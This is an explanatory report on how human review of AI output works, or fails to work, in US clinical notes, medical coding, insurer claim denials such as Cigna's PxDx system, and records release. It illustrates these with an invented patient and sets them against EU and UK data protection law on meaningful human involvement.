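# Human review of AI in clinical documentation, medical billing and the release of patient records

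## How a patient's visit becomes a note, a bill and a released record

When a doctor sees a patient in the United States, someone has to write down what happened. Other clinicians use that record to treat the patient, and the hospital uses it to bill. The insurer may check it before paying, and months later a lawyer or another hospital may ask for a copy. Until recently, people did nearly all of this work. Hospitals and insurers now hand parts of it to AI, usually with a promise that a person checks the result. This arrangement is commonly called a "human in the loop", meaning that an AI output takes effect only after a person who can change or reject it has examined it.

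The steps usually follow the same order. The clinician examines the patient and writes a note. Specialists in clinical documentation integrity (CDI), often nurses, check that the chart states the patient's conditions completely, accurately and with supporting evidence. If something is missing or unclear, they send the clinician a question, called a query. Medical coders then translate the record into standard diagnosis and procedure codes. The billing office puts the codes on a claim, or request for payment, and sends it to the insurer, which pays in full, pays less or refuses. Hospitals call the whole process, from registering the patient to collecting the money, the revenue cycle. Answering requests for copies of records, known as release of information, is separate from the revenue cycle.

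This section follows an invented patient, Joan Pruitt. She is 72 and has had chronic systolic heart failure for years. Her heart pumps weakly, but daily medication keeps the condition stable. She comes to the hospital with a fever, a cough and shortness of breath. An X-ray shows pneumonia, and the hospital admits her for four days. Her heart failure remains stable during the stay. Her weight holds steady, her ankles do not swell, and nobody changes the dose of her diuretic, the drug that keeps fluid from building up. Her insurer is a Medicare Advantage plan, a private plan that the federal government pays to provide Medicare benefits. Her record also includes an older note from a program that treated her for alcohol use disorder. The hospital buys its AI tools for notes and coding from one vendor.

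Hospitals like hers are now common. *Where AI Adoption Is Growing for Health Systems* (Asser, 2026) reports a survey of executives at 120 US health systems by the market research firm Eliciting Insights. In it, 75% said their system used at least one AI application, up from 59% in 2025, though that may mean one department or the whole system. The percentages below come from that article and from Fierce Healthcare's *Health system AI adoption surges in 2026 with execs reporting increased ROI*, which covers the same survey.

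| Step | Who did the work before | What AI does now | Health systems using AI for it, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Note | Clinician, sometimes with a human scribe | Drafts the note from the conversation | 68% |
| Query | CDI specialist | Flags gaps in the chart and suggests queries | 43% |
| Coding | Medical coder | Suggests codes or, in newer products, assigns them | 36% |
| Claim and appeal | Billing staff | Predicts denials; drafts appeals | 25% for predictions; 19% to 21% for appeals |
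| Insurer's decision | Insurer's nurses, doctors and claims staff | Sorts requests, supports decisions, lowers some codes | Outside the survey |
| Release of records | Records staff | Can sort requests and flag sensitive pages | No figure |

### From conversation to note

An AI scribe is software that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* (Kuhn, 2026) describes the stages of this process. A microphone in a phone or tablet picks up the sound in the room, and the device converts it into numbers by measuring the signal thousands of times a second. Speech recognition software turns the numbers into a transcript by estimating which words most probably produced that pattern of sound. Further processing tries to tell the speakers apart and label each as clinician, patient or someone else. A language model, the kind of program behind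 AI chatbots, then receives the transcript and instructions on the note's format. It writes the note piece by piece, predicting at each point what text is likely to come next.

The draft often follows a template that the clinician already knows. In Stanford's emergency department, the draft filled four sections of the usual note (history of the illness, physical examination, results, and assessment and plan) within minutes of the recording ending, according to *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden*. A separate section held an attestation, a statement that the clinician had reviewed the content.

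Each stage works only from what the previous stage produced, so the language model has no direct access to the visit. If a doctor notices swollen ankles but doesn't mention them aloud, the draft will not include them. If the software attributes the doctor's question to the patient, the draft can record it as a symptom the patient reported. *AI for Medical Notes and Coding* (2026), a briefing from GAO, the US Congress's audit office, reports that some products keep neither the recording nor the transcript. In those cases, nobody can later compare the note with the conversation.

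At Mrs. Pruitt's bedside, the admitting doctor says that she has "an acute pneumonia on top of her chronic systolic heart failure." The language model condenses the sentence, and its draft lists "acute on chronic systolic heart failure," a standard medical phrase meaning that long-standing heart failure has suddenly become worse. The doctor used "acute" only to describe the pneumonia. The draft reads smoothly and lists the pneumonia correctly, and the doctor signs it. Hospitals call this step authentication, in which a responsible clinician adopts an entry in the record as their own.

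In June 2025, 62.6% of the 2,784 US hospitals on Epic, the largest electronic record system, had adopted an AI scribe, according to *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (2026). The study counted a hospital as an adopter if its parent health system had installed a scribe or was still installing one, so the figure measures access more than use. A broader national survey found that 31.5% of hospitals had generative AI of any kind in their record system in 2024, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025*.

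The share of visits in which clinicians use an AI scribe is lower than the share of hospitals that have one. Vanderbilt's health system gave a scribe to more than 2,400 clinicians at once in January 2025. By the end of March, the tool had contributed to 20.1% of visit notes, according to Vanderbilt University's *Enterprise wide simultaneous deployment of ambient scribe technology* (2026). In a randomized trial at UCLA, described in Lobentanzer's *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026), doctors used their scribe in roughly 30% to 34% of visits, and about 15% of those who received one never used it. Both sets of figures date from the early months of the technology's spread.

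Doctors report similar rates of use. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 30% of physicians said they used AI to write discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes, and 28% said they used it to document billing codes, charts or visit notes, up from 21% in 2024. In Britain, 14% of 1,003 general practitioners used an AI scribe in August 2025 and another 39% intended to start soon, according to *Ambient AI in primary care*. Ontario's public purchasing agency had approved 20 scribe systems, according to Glauser's *AI Scribes Move Quickly Into Canadian Care Settings* (2026).

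### Query and code

CDI software checks the notes, test results and drug orders for signs of conditions that the doctor left out or described too vaguely. If the doctor had written only "heart failure," the software would probably have suggested a query asking which type it was and whether it was acute or chronic. Mrs. Pruitt's note already includes both details, so the software finds no gap and no query goes out. Checking whether the evidence in the chart supports a documented diagnosis is a separate job, called clinical validation. It might have turned up her steady weight and unchanged diuretic, but nobody does it for her chart.

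Medical coders do not diagnose patients but find what clinicians recorded and translate it into official codes. At Cleveland Clinic, staff typically go through more than 100 documents for a case, such as progress notes, discharge summaries and pathology reports, and choose from more than 140,000 codes. Cleveland Clinic's *AI Tools Boost Efficiency, Patient Experience* reports that coding one patient encounter by hand can take up to an hour.

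Older coding software mostly looked up keywords, while newer tools use language models that read the whole chart. In outline, the model finds each diagnosis and procedure in the documents and matches it to a code. It picks out the principal diagnosis, the main reason for the admission, and marks which conditions the patient already had on arrival. Standard rules then use these codes and markers to place the stay in a payment group, which for many inpatient stays largely determines what the hospital receives.

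Products vary in how much they do without a person. Tools that suggest codes for a coder to review are already in widespread use, GAO notes, while newer ones can assign codes on their own and send some claims onward without a human coder looking at them. AKASA, the company that supplies Cleveland Clinic's coding tools, launched an autonomous product for inpatient stays in October 2026. The company says it takes under 90 seconds a chart, compared with 30 to 60 minutes for a human coder (Pennic, 2026, *AKASA Launches Autonomous Mid-Cycle AI for Inpatient Coding and CDI*). AKASA also says its models reach about one in ten US inpatient discharges. It gave that figure at the launch, so the figure must rest largely on the company's earlier products, and it doesn't measure how many charts go out without a person reading them. Simpler billing software spread earlier. Hospitals' use of predictive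 AI to simplify or automate billing rose by 25 percentage points between 2023 and 2024, according to ASTP (2025), the federal office for health information technology.

At Mrs. Pruitt's hospital, a coder still reviews the tool's suggested diagnosis codes. The tool finds acute on chronic systolic heart failure in the signed note and suggests I50.23, rather than I50.22, the code for chronic systolic heart failure. The coder opens the note, sees the same phrase and accepts the suggestion. I50.23 is the correct code for the diagnosis in the note. When listed with pneumonia, it also usually brings the hospital a larger payment than I50.22 would.

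### The claim and the insurer's answer

A claim lists codes, dates and charges, but normally doesn't include the notes behind them. The plan therefore receives the code I50.23 but no record of what the doctor said at the bedside. If the plan requests the chart, it will find a signed note that matches the code, but also weights and drug orders that don't fit the code well.

For some services, the insurer decides before treatment whether to cover them, which is called prior authorization. A doctor's office submits a request, and the insurer compares it with its own medical policy. Staff on both sides have traditionally done this by hand, and only 40% of these transactions are automated, according to *Administrative AI* (2026) from the Peterson Health Technology Institute (PHTI). PHTI based the report on a January 2026 workshop with leaders from hospitals, insurers, technology companies and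 federal agencies. Hospitals use AI to draft the justification, fill in the form and write the appeal if the insurer refuses. Insurers use it to sort requests by complexity and support decisions. Several participants had seen automated systems trade messages over a single request, which they called "bot wars." Medicare's administrators are also testing AI-assisted prior authorization for a limited set of services in the traditional program.

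Insurers also use AI after treatment. Some run algorithms that look for unusually high billing codes and automatically adjust them, a practice called downcoding. An insurer's decision to deny, reduce or delay coverage, usually on grounds of medical necessity, is called an adverse determination. PHTI describes AI as increasingly common among insurers but doesn't report what share of them use it. Mrs. Pruitt's plan could have lowered the heart failure code or disputed the stay, but it pays the claim as the hospital submitted it.

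### The request for the record

Nine months later, a lawyer handling a car accident injury claim asks the hospital for Mrs. Pruitt's complete record. The records staff have to confirm that the request is valid and that they have the right patient, gather the pages, remove anything they aren't allowed to release, and send the copy. Software can sort the incoming requests, collect the documents and flag sensitive passages. It is unclear how many hospitals use AI for this, and none of the survey categories that Asser reports covers it.

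Most hospitals still send some records by mail or fax, even as more use national electronic networks. *Progress on Interoperability and Ongoing Improvements* (Patel, Richwine and colleagues, 2026) reports that 73% of hospitals sent patient information by mail or fax in 2025, compared with 71% in 2018, while the share using national electronic networks rose from 35% to 75%. Patients can also bypass the records office. In 2024, 99% of hospitals let patients view their health information online and 84% let them transmit it to a third party, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals made EHR engagement gains but key gaps remain*.

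Mrs. Pruitt's file contains "acute on chronic systolic heart failure" more than once because the doctor who wrote the discharge summary took the phrase from the admission note. A reader of the copy sees two documents that agree, although one only repeats the other. The alcohol treatment note poses a different problem because federal confidentiality rules may forbid the hospital to send it without her consent, even though everything in it is true. A program that only gathers pages would include both the repeated diagnosis and the treatment note.

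### Who gains and who loses

The hospital gains at first, because the wrong code pays more. If the plan or a government auditor later finds the error, the hospital may have to return the money and could face penalties. A draft that leaves out a real condition can instead leave the hospital underpaid. Hospitals generally report that the tools pay for themselves. Among systems that measured the return, 71% put it at twice the cost or more for AI documentation improvement, and 61% did so for scribes, Asser reports. PHTI cites one hospital group where, after doctors began using a scribe, they billed more visits at the two highest levels of complexity and revenue rose by $1,004 per provider per month. That figure comes from a case study of one vendor's product, and it doesn't show whether the increase came from mistakes or from work that doctors had always done but never fully written down.

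Insurers bear the cost in either case, at least until they raise premiums. The consulting firm PwC expects medical costs in employer plans to rise by 9% in 2027 and lists hospitals' use of AI documentation among the largest causes, according to Axios' *How AI is making health care even less affordable* (2026). The American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026) calls such claims unsubstantiated and points to an aging population and to hospitals' legal duty to code properly. Insurers can also profit from an incomplete record, because a missing diagnosis gives them grounds to pay less.

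The vendor earns its fee by saving time and raising revenue. Clinicians remain responsible for the notes they sign, as Kuhn points out, so an error probably affects the vendor mainly through a complaint or a lost contract. Vendors are also expanding into later steps of the process. *Abridge expands into mid-revenue cycle* (Cass, 2026) reports that Abridge, a maker of AI scribes, launched a tool in September 2026 that reviews documentation and coding before the bill goes out. Mrs. Pruitt's hospital has a similar setup, in which the vendor's coding tool works from what the same vendor's scribe wrote, including any wrong phrase.

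The scribe also helps Mrs. Pruitt by letting her doctor look at her instead of at a keyboard, which the Canadian physicians in Glauser's article considered one of the main benefits. But she could be harmed in more ways than anyone else. A more complex code can raise a patient's share of the bill. The next doctor to open her chart may believe that her heart failure recently flared up and change her drugs as a result. In the injury case, the other side could argue that a failing heart explains her symptoms better than the accident does. If the alcohol treatment note goes out with the rest of her records, the hospital cannot undo the disclosure. She can read the admission note online, but few patients would know that "acute on chronic" describes a flare-up they never had.

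## What counts as human review

Mrs. Pruitt's doctor signed a note describing a heart failure flare-up that she never had, and a coder then accepted the billing code for it. Whether either of them reviewed the AI's work depends on what "review" means, and people use the word in several ways.

A human in the loop has to look at the particular AI output before it takes effect and be able to stop it. An output takes effect when somebody relies on it, for instance when a nurse treats the patient from the note or the billing office sends the claim. The table shows what would happen to Mrs. Pruitt's heart failure code, I50.23, under this arrangement and under four others that are easy to confuse with it.

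| Arrangement | What happens to the code | Can a person stop it before the claim goes out? |
|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | A coder checks it against the chart, then accepts, changes or rejects it | Yes |
| Human on the loop | Software sends it; a supervisor watches the system as a whole | Only if something draws attention to this claim |
| After-the-fact audit | Software sends it; an auditor may read the chart weeks later | No, though the hospital can correct the claim |
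| Bare signature | Someone clicks "approve" without reading | In theory, but that person has no reason to |
| Legal responsibility alone | Software sends it; the hospital answers for any error | No |

A supervisor on the loop usually works from alerts and totals, and can pause the system. The supervisor would probably notice if the share of heart failure patients coded as acute doubled overnight, but would not see one wrong code among thousands. An auditor reads individual charts, but only after the insurer has the claim. A signature or legal liability determines who answers for a mistake. Liability may well make people read more carefully, but a hospital can be fully liable for a claim that nobody on its staff has seen.

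### What a reviewer needs

Human review achieves little unless the reviewer has a real chance of finding errors in the AI's output. The reviewer needs access to the source material, competence, enough time and the authority to overrule the AI, and the review needs a record of what the reviewer did. Any one of these can be missing while the others are in place. If someone signs off without the time, information or authority to find errors, the review is nominal.

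Suppose a colleague of Mrs. Pruitt's doctor signs the draft note the next morning. The colleague is a good physician with a free hour and full authority to edit the note, which says that Mrs. Pruitt denied having chest pain. But the colleague wasn't in the room and the vendor has deleted the recording, so the colleague can't tell whether she said that, said the opposite or never heard the question. Without the recording or their own memory of the visit, the colleague can check little more than whether the note sounds plausible.

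A new billing clerk may have the whole chart, enough time and permission to change any code, but lack the clinical knowledge to review the coding. For example, the chart may show steady weights and an unchanged diuretic dose. A clerk who doesn't know that a flare-up of heart failure usually brings weight gain and a higher dose won't recognize these as evidence against a flare-up.

Time is the condition that employers can most easily take away. Dr. Debby Day reviewed cases for the insurer Cigna for nearly 15 years, working from files prepared by the company's nurses. *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) reports that she kept finding the wrong name, the wrong body part or the wrong disease. In one file, for a newborn who needed an epilepsy evaluation, the nurse had listed the mother as the patient. Day's correction prevented an almost certain denial.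 She said her bosses told her to work faster or risk losing her job. People made these mistakes, but a doctor checking AI output under the same pressure would also have to work faster or risk losing the job. If a colleague with Day's training, files and powers had skipped the check to meet the target, lack of time would have been the only reason.

A coder lacks authority if she notices that the patient's weights don't fit I50.23 but can only accept the code or send the chart to a queue that returns it with the same code. A coder whose manager counts every override against her has little more authority, even though the software lets her change anything.

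A reviewer who keeps no record can still catch a mistake, so the patient whose chart is reviewed doesn't need one. The record is for everyone who relies on the hospital's promise of review. If a coder reads the chart and corrects the tool's code from I50.23 to I50.22 without recording the review, the claim is right. But when an auditor later asks how the hospital checks its codes, nobody can tell that chart from one that a coder approved without checking, and nobody learns that the tool misread it.

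Most of these conditions also appear in the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance on automated decision-making from Britain's data protection regulator. Under the draft, a reviewer should be able to influence the outcome, have the authority to alter it, understand the system's limitations and take the relevant data into account. The organization should record how the reviewer was involved. The draft sets no minimum time, but its criteria are hard to meet in a few seconds.

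A reviewer who has everything on the list can still miss the error. Mrs. Pruitt's admitting doctor had been at the bedside, knew the medicine and could edit the draft. If the doctor also had time to read it properly, that was a real review that failed, and how often such reviews fail has to be measured. A promise that "a person checks the result" is also incomplete unless it states what the person checks the result against. The coder opened the signed note, found the phrase and confirmed that the code matched it. That was a sound review of whether the code fitted the note, but it did not check whether Mrs. Pruitt's heart failure had become worse.

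### Cigna's PxDx system

The best-known dispute over nominal review concerns a Cigna system called PxDx, short for procedure-to-diagnosis. ProPublica described it in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023), an investigation with The Capitol Forum based on internal documents and interviews with former employees.

Cigna's staff drew up a list of tests and procedures, with the diagnoses for which the company would cover each one. Software compared the codes on incoming claims with the list. If the procedure and diagnosis matched, Cigna could pay automatically. If they didn't, the software marked the claim for denial and sent it to a medical director, a doctor Cigna employs to review claims. Former employees said the directors signed these denials in batches without opening the patient's file. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time,"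 one said. The patient then received a letter, signed by the director, saying that the service was not medically necessary. The patient could appeal.

The design saved money because an ordinary denial, in which a nurse and then a doctor looked at the claim, could cost a few hundred dollars. Many of the tests cost about the same, so Cigna had paid for them. In 2014 it considered adding a nerve test to the list, and estimated that it would deny more than 17,800 claims a year that it had previously paid and save roughly $2.4 million. It expected only 5% of people to appeal a PxDx denial.

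According to the documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That comes to about 100 hours of doctors' time, compared with 5,000 hours if they had spent one minute on each claim.

Cigna disputes much of this. In a statement quoted in *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* (Hilton, 2025), the company said that PxDx speeds up payment for common, low-cost services, that it "is not powered by AI or an algorithm," and that no one goes without care, since the review happens after treatment. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing that sets out both sides' positions, Cigna's lawyers wrote that medical directors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information submitted with the claim,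 and approved the denial only if they agreed with it. The lawyers called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but did not give another.

Whether PxDx is AI matters little here, since a doctor can rubber-stamp a lookup table's output as easily as a language model's. Cigna's better argument is that there was little to review. If the policy doesn't cover a test for the diagnosis listed on the claim, a doctor can confirm that very quickly. Dr. Alan Muney, who helped develop the system, told ProPublica that it was meant to stop payment for care that Cigna considered unneeded or even harmful.

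That argument is weak because the denial letters contained a medical judgment about a patient, and two codes may not be enough to support one. Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, had bone pain, and his doctor ordered a $350 blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna denied the claim through PxDx. On appeal, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because the records showed no earlier deficiency, though he probably couldn't have documented one without a test. An outside doctor then read the medical record and found the test justified, and Cigna paid. The case shows an error that a reader of the chart could find and a comparison of codes did not reveal, though one case can't show how often PxDx was wrong. So even on Cigna's account, the directors had enough information to check a claim against the policy, but probably not enough to decide whether this patient needed the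 test.

Patients sued Cigna in July 2023. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California let part of the case continue in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). Cigna's plans promised that a medical director would decide medical necessity, and Cigna argued that its process kept that promise because doctors signed the denials. Judge Dale Drozd found that this reading, which would let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button," contradicted the plain language of the plans. He also found that the patients had adequately alleged that Cigna violated a California law that allows only licensed professionals to make such denials. He wrote that doctors who spent the alleged 1.2 seconds on a denial could not even provide oversight of the algorithm.

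At that stage a judge has to accept the plaintiffs' factual allegations as true, so the order doesn't establish what Cigna's doctors did. The patients also lost on several points. The judge dismissed their claim for the unpaid benefits because they hadn't identified plan terms that entitled them to coverage. Three of the six couldn't challenge PxDx because Cigna's records didn't show that it had been used on their claims. A Cigna medical officer had sworn that every PxDx denial produces a separate letter and that the company had none for those three patients, who offered no evidence to the contrary.

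No trial has taken place. In August 2026 the two sides filed a *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), which names two remaining plaintiffs. By then Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. The parties proposed a deadline of October 29, 2026 for the plaintiffs to ask to represent a class of patients, with further briefs on that request running to March 2027. An earlier order had set the trial for November 30, 2027. The lawyers are sharing witness interviews with a similar case under way in Connecticut, *Snyder v. The Cigna Group*.

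### Fifty notes, one summary and a second AI

A clinician who signs fifty AI-drafted notes at the end of the day is harder to judge than a Cigna medical director, because the clinician saw every patient. Spending two minutes on each note would take her an hour and forty minutes. If she clears them all in ten minutes, each gets 12 seconds, which is enough to spot a missing section but hardly enough to read a page. By evening, she may also confuse the knee pain at 9:40 with the knee pain at 11:15, and without a recording, her memory is her main source for what the patient said. The fifty signatures could therefore include some real reviews, probably of the last or strangest visits, and many nominal ones. If a colleague has already acted on a draft at noon, careful reading at six o'clock is too late to count as review before that use.

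A coder who sees only the AI's summary of a chart can catch a code that doesn't match the summary, but not an error in the summary itself, even with plenty of time and full authority to change the code. Mrs. Pruitt's summary would read "acute on chronic systolic heart failure," and I50.23 would match it whether or not her chart supported that diagnosis. Links from each line of the summary to the chart page behind it would fix this, provided the coder has time to open them and does. Without the links, the coder is in much the same position as a medical director who sees a diagnosis code and no patient file.

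A check by a second AI does not count as human review, however good that AI is. It may still be worth having, because the second AI isn't affected by fatigue and can compare a note with a full transcript in seconds. But if it comes from the same vendor as the first or learned from similar data, it may repeat the first one's errors, such as misreading "acute". It also can't be held accountable by a patient or a licensing board. If it flags ten notes out of fifty and a doctor reads those ten against the source, only those ten have had human review. The hospital should describe the other forty as machine-checked.

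### Where data protection law draws the line

European and British lawmakers have had to decide when a person's involvement in a decision is real enough to change its legal status. Their rules don't apply to Mrs. Pruitt's hospital, but they are the most developed attempt to write the difference between real and token involvement into law.

Under Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people generally have a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Privacy Track's *Automated Individual Decision-Making* lists exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorized by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Because of the word "solely," an organization could try to escape the article by having someone click a button. EU regulators addressed this in 2018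 with guidelines that require oversight to be more than a token gesture and to come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. In its 2023 SCHUFA ruling on credit scores, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be the automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. By the same reasoning, a PxDx-style flag that doctors almost always approve might count as the decision, even if a doctor signs off on it afterward. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, links Article 22 to an €825 million fine against Uber.

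Britain has since rewritten its version. The new Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR treat a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision." Anyone applying this test must also consider how far the decision rests on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. If a solely automated decision is significant, the organization must tell the person affected about it and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. According to Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, these safeguards have applied since February 5, 2026, but don't cover decisions with meaningful human involvement, even where AI strongly influences the result. An organization that can show such involvement therefore has fewer duties toward the person affected, which gives it a reason to overstate what its reviewers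 do.

The new rules are looser than the old ones for most personal data, but health data remains under tighter limits. A solely automated significant decision that uses health data requires either the person's explicit consent, or both a substantial public interest and a contract or law that calls for the decision. Whether a decision by a hospital or health insurer is lawful can therefore depend on whether the human reviewer is real or nominal.

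Timing matters in Britain, as it does in the definition of a human in the loop. The ICO draft requires a person to be involved in every case before the organization applies the decision. Occasional spot checks aren't enough, because they leave some decisions unchecked. Human intervention after a complaint is a safeguard for an automated decision and doesn't make it a human one. Cigna's appeals would be this kind of safeguard.

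Under the ICO's draft, designing the system doesn't count as involvement either. That would weaken Cigna's argument in California that its directors could work quickly because they relied on carefully researched coverage policies. But another example in the draft would help an insurer. If a business decides in advance which payment cards it accepts, and software rejects the others, the ICO regards that as a human decision that the software merely applies. A list of approved tests and diagnoses looks rather like a list of accepted cards. The draft doesn't settle whether the comparison holds when the insurer also tells a patient that a test was medically unnecessary, but it probably fails there, because the insurer is then assessing the patient's case.

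Most AI-drafted notes would probably fall outside these rules, because a note is rarely in itself a decision with significant effects. A denial of coverage is much more clearly such a decision, and the ICO lists the denial of insurance among the effects to consider.

Organizations also misjudge whether their own decisions count as human-reviewed. The ICO spoke with 30 employers about automated recruitment between March 2025 and January 2026. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* quotes the ICO's conclusion that many were probably making solely automated decisions, often without realizing it. The finding is about hiring and doesn't give a rate, but an insurer or hospital could make the same mistake in good faith.

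The British test may still change. The ICO (2026) closed its consultation on the draft guidance on May 29, and a statutory code on AI and automated decisions is being prepared, according to *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (Rijo, 2026). With Parliament's approval, ministers can also make regulations declaring whether a particular kind of human involvement is meaningful.

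## Legal requirement, ethical duty and good practice

A hospital may promise human review of its AI because a law requires it, because it owes the review to its patients, or simply because review catches mistakes. The reason matters when review becomes expensive. Managers are free to drop review that is only good practice, but they risk a penalty if the law requires it. If they owe the review to patients, dropping it wrongs those patients even if nobody finds out.

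Three questions sort most cases, and a reader can put them to any use of AI:

1. Who must act?
2. What happens if nobody does?
3. Who can enforce it?

Review is a legal requirement if an outsider has the power to penalize a particular person or organization for skipping it. It is an ethical duty if skipping it would wrong somebody, whether or not an outsider can intervene. It is good practice if skipping it would make the hospital's own work worse. A single review can be all three.

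A rule requires human review if a hospital would break it by skipping the review of an AI-generated note that turned out to be correct. If the hospital faces consequences only when the note is wrong, the law punishes the error and leaves the hospital to decide how to avoid it.

| Source of the duty | Who must act | What happens if nobody reviews | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law that names human review | The clinician, hospital or insurer it names | A breach, even if the output is correct | A government agency, sometimes a patient |
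| Rule that requires a human act, such as a signature | The person who signs or decides | No signature is a breach; a signature on an unread note may pass | Regulators, accreditors, insurers |
| Liability for errors | Nobody in particular | Nothing, until an error causes harm or a false bill | The injured patient or the government |
| License, accreditation or contract | Whoever holds or signed it | Discipline, loss of status or a claim for breach | Licensing board, accreditor or the other party |
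| Professional code | Members of the profession | Criticism, sometimes discipline | The professional body |
| Guidance | Whoever chooses to follow it | Nothing directly | Nobody |

### Where a legal duty comes from

Some US laws explicitly require human review. According to the law firm Baker Donelson's *AI Governance in Health Care*, Texas requires practitioners to review records created by AI, and a growing number of states prohibit insurers from denying prior authorization based on AI alone. A Texas doctor who skips the review violates the requirement even if the record has no errors.

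Other rules require a human act but only imply that someone must review the record. For instance, the responsible clinician has to sign a hospital note. A signature makes little sense unless the signer has read the note, but a doctor who signs without reading it may still comply with the rule as written.

In the US, software that helps to diagnose or treat disease can count as a medical device, which the Food and Drug Administration regulates. The American Hospital Association's *AHA Response to HHS RFI on AI in Health Care* (2026) explains that Congress exempted certain decision-support tools on the understanding that a clinician independently reviews their recommendations. That condition falls mainly on the vendor, who has to build a tool that a clinician can review. A doctor who follows the tool's recommendations without reviewing them may be careless, but hasn't broken the device law.

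Liability rules apply only once something has gone wrong. The False Claims Act penalizes knowingly false bills to the government, and HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, limits what a hospital may disclose. Neither contains a general requirement that a person check every code or page. A hospital could skip the review if its software never made a mistake, but no hospital can count on that.

For doctors, the equivalent is malpractice law. In its November 2024 policy report, *Augmented Intelligence Development, Deployment, and Use in Health Care*, the American Medical Association found no clear legal standard for how far a doctor may rely on a diagnosis that AI suggests. It expected the answer to come from the standard of care, meaning what a competent doctor in the same specialty would do, which it expected to change as AI improves. It also raised the possibility that a doctor might one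 day be liable for relying on personal judgment instead of using AI.

A license, an accreditation or a contract binds only those who hold or sign it, but it can impose strict duties on them. Cigna's plans promised that a medical director would decide medical necessity, which gave patients a basis to sue. Contracts also determine who is responsible for a duty. Baker Donelson reports that most vendor agreements leave consent, notification and compliance to the health care organization. A hospital that buys an AI scribe therefore usually can't pass those duties back to the company that made it.

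Voluntary guidance can gain legal weight without a new law. In negligence cases, courts have long used published guidance as evidence of what a reasonable hospital would have done. Baker Donelson, a law firm that sells advice on the subject, predicts that organizations without a governance framework will face more scrutiny as the industry settles on common standards.

In Mrs. Pruitt's case, the test gives different results for different checks on the same chart. A rule required the doctor to sign the note, so leaving it unsigned would have been a breach even if every word were true. The coder's check was probably required by the hospital's own policy. If nobody had checked the code and it had been right, outsiders would have had little to complain about, so legally the check was good practice. But the code was wrong and the plan paid on it, so the error creates liability. The hospital also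 had an ethical duty to her to check the code, because a wrong one can raise her share of the bill.

### The ethical argument

That last claim needs support, since plenty of useful checks are not duties. The argument for a duty runs as follows:

1. Someone must be able to answer for a statement about a patient.
2. The person affected usually cannot check the statement.
3. A wrong statement can do serious harm that is hard to undo.
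4. So someone who is able to check the statement owes the patient a check before anybody relies on it.

Someone has to answer for what a medical record says because other people act on it. If the chart states that Mrs. Pruitt's heart failure flared up, another doctor may change her drugs. When she asks why the chart says so, somebody owes her an explanation, and must be willing to correct the entry if it is wrong and accept the consequences. Software can't lose a license or make amends, so a person or an institution has to take responsibility for the entry, which is hard to do if nobody has read it.

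A reviewer may serve mainly to absorb blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone," after the part of a car that takes the force of a crash to protect the driver. She argues that the human operator nearest to an automated system can be blamed for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the system and its makers. Her cases include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. A clinician who clears fifty AI drafts in ten minutes fits the description well. The clinician's name is on the note, even though the hospital set the pace and the vendor deleted the recording.

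Elish's point accepts the premise but changes who is responsible. If the hospital decides how much time a reviewer gets, the hospital should be responsible for what the reviewer had no time to find. Similarly, the American Medical Association's policy is that where an organization mandates an AI system in a way that prevents doctors from reducing the risk, whoever issued the mandate must bear all the applicable liability. That is what the association wants the law to be, and courts may disagree.

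Patients can check some statements themselves but not others. Mrs. Pruitt knows better than anyone whether she said she had chest pain. She is unlikely to know what "acute on chronic" means, has probably never seen the code, and can't inspect an algorithm that she hasn't heard of. Her doctor may not know about the algorithm either. Only 23% of plans disclosed to providers how and when they use AI, according to a National Association of Insurance Commissioners survey of insurers in 16 states, cited by the American Hospital Association. So this part of the argument is strong for codes and coverage decisions and weaker for the history that the patient gave in her own words.

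If a hospital must review notes because patients can't find the errors themselves, a reviewer who can't find them either doesn't fulfil that duty. A review that finds nothing is enough when the note is right. But if the reviewer missed an error because the source has gone or the queue is too long, the review is nominal and the hospital still owes the patient a check. A nominal review might even leave her worse off, because the next doctor will trust a note that someone has signed.

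Harm varies even more between outputs. A hospital cannot undo the disclosure of a note about alcohol treatment once a stranger has read it. A denial can delay care until it is too late to help. A wrong billing code is usually less serious because the hospital can correct the claim and return the money, although the diagnosis behind it may keep misleading clinicians.

If the AI is more accurate than the staff, insisting on human review could harm patients. AI may already be more accurate in some hospitals for narrow tasks, such as matching a clearly documented diagnosis to its code. As a hypothetical example, suppose software codes 1,000 charts and gets 20 wrong. A reviewer corrects half of the errors, which leaves 10. If she also wrongly changes 2% of the 980 correct codes, she adds about 20 errors, and the total rises to about 30. If she wrongly changes only 0.5%, she adds about 5, and the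 total falls to about 15. In this example, review reduces errors only if she wrongly changes less than about 1% of the correct codes. At two minutes a chart, it would also take more than 33 hours, which the hospital might have used for something more useful to patients.

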